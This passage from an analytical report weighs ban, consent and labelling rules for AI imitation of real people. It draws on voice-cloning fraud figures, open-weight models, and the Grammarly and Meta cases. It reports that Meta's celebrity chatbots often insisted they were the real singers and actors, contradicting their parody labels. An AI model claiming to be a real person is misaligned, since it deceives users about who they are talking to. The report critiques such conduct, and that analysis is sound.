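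Some newer services have the same weakness. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish voice-cloning system, reports that the system's professional clones require a live reading and a match with the speaker's voice. For its instant clones, the only safeguard against misuse is the user's statement that the speaker has agreed.

ElevenLabs probably has the best data on whether blocking works. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ask the company how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many it had stopped as they happened, and what success rate it estimated (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She was in effect asking for *b*. ElevenLabs' page on election safeguards, updated in October, describes the blocking system but gives none of these numbers.

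### Which tools fraudsters use

Estimating *a* is harder, because a victim rarely learns what software a caller used. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) notes that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, up from $2.95 billion the year before, but these totals include scams without AI. The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.87 billion in scam losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 (Winters, 2026, *The AI Deception Machine*). The $893 million includes AI-related scams that didn't use cloned voices, but it leaves out losses by victims who never suspected AI.

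Surveys do not solve this problem, because people who cannot recognise a cloned voice cannot reliably say how many they have heard. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) cites an estimate by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a cloned voice in the previous 12 months. Of those, 40% said they had been scammed. Together, these figures imply that voice clones had scammed about one UK resident in ten within a year, which is hard to believe.

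Winters argues that scammers use AI tools that companies sell openly, as well as open-source and dark-web ones. TrendAI's *Deepfake It Til You Make It* reports that criminals can exploit commercial deepfake tools and no longer need custom-built underground services. TrendAI works in security and has an interest in the threat, but the claim fits the audits, since criminals have little reason to build a tool when a website offers the same thing for a few dollars. The claim suggests that refusals by commercial services would matter, but it doesn't show how much.

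Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison after taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims said they had heard a relative's cloned voice, but the letter does not identify the software. A consent check might have stopped the callers if they used a website, but no company could have refused them if they ran a model on their own computer.

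### Models that nobody can recall

Many capable voice models can be run without a company's involvement. *AUDETER* (2025), a collection of synthetic speech for testing detectors, links to public code for the 11 text-to-speech models it used. *Perceptible or Not?* (2026) used ten generators, including two of those models, to make 25,000 clips. Software that changes a speaker's voice during a live call is also free to download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026).

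The maker of an open-weight model can publish a licence that forbids impersonation, but it cannot see what anyone does with a copy. Users can alter their copies to leave out a consent check, a watermark or a spoken disclaimer. Open-weight models therefore weaken marking and labelling as much as they weaken refusal. Signing genuine speech is less affected, because it does not depend on the forger's software.

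Twenty-five French voice actors used legal pressure to make two platforms, Fish Audio and VoiceDub, remove 47 models that imitated their voices without consent or payment, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026). But *AUDETER* lists a speech model under Fish Audio's name among those with public code. Removing a voice from a website doesn't stop anyone from running such a model at home with a recording of the same actor.

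Refusal still makes impersonation harder. Without a commercial service, Kramer would have needed an impressionist or someone who could set up a model. A fraud ring can spread that effort over thousands of calls, so *r* is probably much higher for organised criminals than for a consultant acting once, two days before a primary. Security researchers quoted in Hassan's letter found that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could clone voices in real time, which suggests that the extra effort is shrinking.

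A company that keeps its model's parameters private can strengthen its checks later. *Alania-2*'s makers have not released its parameters, so they could extend the live reading to instant clones at any time, but publishing the parameters would permanently remove that option.

Refusal prevents less forgery in text than in audio, because anybody can type a false statement and put a minister's name under it, while a forger needs software to speak in the minister's voice. A chatbot mainly makes the text more polished and lets the forger hold many deceptive conversations at once. Models complied with requests to impersonate people in both the *Question Time* experiment and the tests by Shi and colleagues. Those tests date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently.

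### When the company does the impersonating

Rules for refusing users' requests are written for cases where a user wants the imitation and the company can refuse. In two recent cases, a company put the imitation in its own product.

In 2025, Grammarly introduced a feature called "expert review". Paying users pasted in their work and received AI-generated comments "inspired" by named authors and academics, living and dead, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of those named appear to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Wired exposed the feature on 4 March 2026, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. A week later, the journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, alleging that the tool used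 hundreds of real people's names without consent, according to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*. The company withdrew the feature the same day, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*.

Grammarly presented the tool as AI, so customers would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label. They might still have thought that Pinker had let Grammarly use his name or had helped to shape the tool's advice. A consent rule would have stopped the feature, while a label rule would have helped only if it had required Grammarly to state that the people on the list had taken no part.

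Meta's case is more troubling because labels were often present. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used celebrities' names. Users made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. People interacted more than 10 million times with that employee's bots, some of which played invented characters. Meta said she made them for product testing.

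Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but a spokesman told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Many had that label, but some did not. During several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. A notice beside the chat cannot do much if the chatbot contradicts it. A labelling rule for chatbots therefore has to cover their replies as well as the page, especially when a user sincerely asks who they are talking to.

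### Six requests

The table applies the three refusal rules to requests that a company might receive.

| Request | No imitation at all | Consent required | Label required in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious parody of a prime minister's speech | Refused | Refused unless the prime minister agrees | Allowed with a label |
| A practice debate against a named senator | Refused | Refused unless the senator agrees | Allowed with a label |
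| A history lesson with a dead leader | Refused | Refused unless someone may consent for the dead | Allowed with a label |
| A post that a politician's own office wants drafted | Refused | Allowed if the office can prove its authority | Allowed with a label, which the office will delete |
| A realistic resignation statement by a living minister | Refused | Refused unless the minister agrees | Allowed with a label |
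| A phone agent that claims to be a relative of the person it calls | Refused | Allowed if the relative agrees | Allowed only if the agent discloses that it is AI |

A total ban on AI-generated speech attributed to real people would block parody as well as false resignation announcements. A student could still ask for a summary of a senator's arguments, but could not practise debating a simulated version of the senator.

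Requiring consent would make the practice debate almost impossible, because a senator has no reason to help an opponent's staff prepare. To allow the history lesson, the rule would need a date after which consent is no longer required, since there is no sensible way to get consent on behalf of Abraham Lincoln.

The parody, the debate and the history lesson can all go ahead with a label and lose little by it. The student in the debate already knows that the real senator is not speaking. Pupils in the history lesson will know the same about Lincoln, but some may copy an invented sentence into an essay as his. A useful notice would therefore distinguish words that Lincoln is known to have said from those that the model made up, which "AI-generated" does not do.

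The label rule works worst for the politician's own office. The politician will approve the post, so a notice calling it an imitation would cast doubt on a genuine statement. Accepting consent instead of a label would solve this in principle, but anyone could type a request claiming to be from the office. A company could verify the office's account once and then accept its requests without asking for proof again, much as OpenAI limits custom voices to customers it has approved.

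The resignation statement is the hardest case for anyone who favours accepting either consent or a label. It could move markets or bring down a government within an hour, yet the company would write it for any stranger who accepted a notice at the top. The company could make an exception by requiring the person's consent for realistic statements that would have serious consequences if people believed them, such as resignations, confessions and instructions to voters. Novelists would lose little, because they can use fictional ministers. But the company would have to judge content, which simple rules are supposed to avoid, and the exception would also restrict comedians who write resignation speeches as satire.

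Consent from the person being imitated does not protect the person who answers the phone. If a grandson authorises an agent to ring his grandmother in his voice and chat as though it were him, he has agreed to the imitation, but she has not agreed to be deceived. Such a call should therefore need both his consent and disclosure to her that the caller is an AI.

The danger is greater when the relative knows nothing about the call. Ferraro told the Senate committee that in February 2020 a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly sent $9,000 in bail money after hearing what he took for his son's voice, and stopped only when his real son called. A company that hosts a phone agent can end the call if the agent starts asking for money. ElevenLabs says its automated systems can block some fraudulent content before speech is generated. No provider can intervene in these ways once a user has downloaded a clip or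 copied a text.

### A label that takes a second to delete

Anyone can remove the label at the top of a false resignation statement, but a label can still prevent accidents among people who do not want to deceive. A staff member who finds a practice speech attributed to a senator in a shared folder will see that it is not real. Reporters who paste material from several tools into their notes would have the same warning, though not for words that the software invented by mistake, as in the Ars Technica case.

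A label helps later readers only if the people who pass the text on keep it. If each person keeps the label 90% of the time, 59% of copies still have it after five steps. At 70%, 17% do. A notice written into the piece, such as an opening joke that names the parody's author, should last longer than a separate line that can be deleted. Even a label that survives will not fully protect the minister, since many people in the fake-confession experiments judged the speaker guilty despite a clear warning.

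A deleted label can also be evidence. If a service labels every such statement, a copy without the label shows that somebody removed it, so a claim of innocent misunderstanding is less convincing. This could help under laws like the Texas ban on campaign deepfakes, which require prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive. The missing label does not identify the person responsible, because the first user may have shared the text with its label and someone else may have removed it.

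Prosecutors would also have to show that the statement came from that service. A text watermark would often fail to show this for short statements. With the scores used earlier to illustrate text watermarks, a detector would catch only about a third of marked 100-word passages. A stored copy of the output, linked to an account, would be far better evidence, but the company would have to keep what its customers write. A missing label would also no longer suggest bad intent if politicians' offices had to remove labels from their own approved posts every day. Waiving the label for verified offices would therefore make a missing label more useful as evidence against others.

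### What refusal costs honest users

A filter that is right most of the time can still turn away many more honest people than forgers. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests to write in a real person's name, 100 of them from people who intend to deceive. A filter that refuses 90% of the deceptive requests and only 5% of the honest ones would stop 90 forgers and 495 honest users, more than five for each forger. A comedian who is refused loses an afternoon, and a teacher gives a duller lesson. Preventing one fraud that uses a cloned voice may be worth several such refusals, but preventing one written parody that people could have typed themselves probably isn't.

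People who depend on synthetic speech could lose the most from refusal. A patient who can no longer speak could not pass a live voice check, even to use their own banked voice. Services would need another way to verify these users, such as confirmation from a speech therapist. The benefit they could lose is substantial. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes research in which listeners understood voice clones better in background noise than they understood the original speakers.

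Some disabled users want safeguards themselves. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a design study of speech technology with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, participants worried that others might misuse copies of their voices. They linked this worry to their experience that how they sound can affect how seriously people take them. They proposed safeguards including explicit consent, openness about synthetic speech and accountability for misuse. A consent rule with a workable alternative to the live check would provide much of what they asked for.

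### What evidence would favour each rule

The case for requiring consent for voice cloning would be much stronger if companies answered Hassan's questions and showed that they stop most unauthorised cloning attempts. It would also be stronger if police traced many fraudulent calls to commercial services. If most of the calls came from open-weight models, consent checks would inconvenience honest customers and prevent little fraud, and the money might do more good in banks' payment checks or in teaching families to ring back.

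A labelling rule deserves more support if notices usually stay attached when people share a text. Researchers could measure this by publishing harmless labelled parodies and tracking how many copies keep the label. The rule deserves less support if readers who see the notice still act on the words, or if false statements like the resignation regularly spread before anyone finds the labelled original.

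A total ban is reasonable only if nearly all imitations of a certain kind are harmful and neither consent nor labels would prevent the harm. That is very unlikely for writing in another person's name, which speechwriters do every day. It is much more plausible for phone agents that pose as someone's relative and ask for money, since hardly any honest customers would want them.
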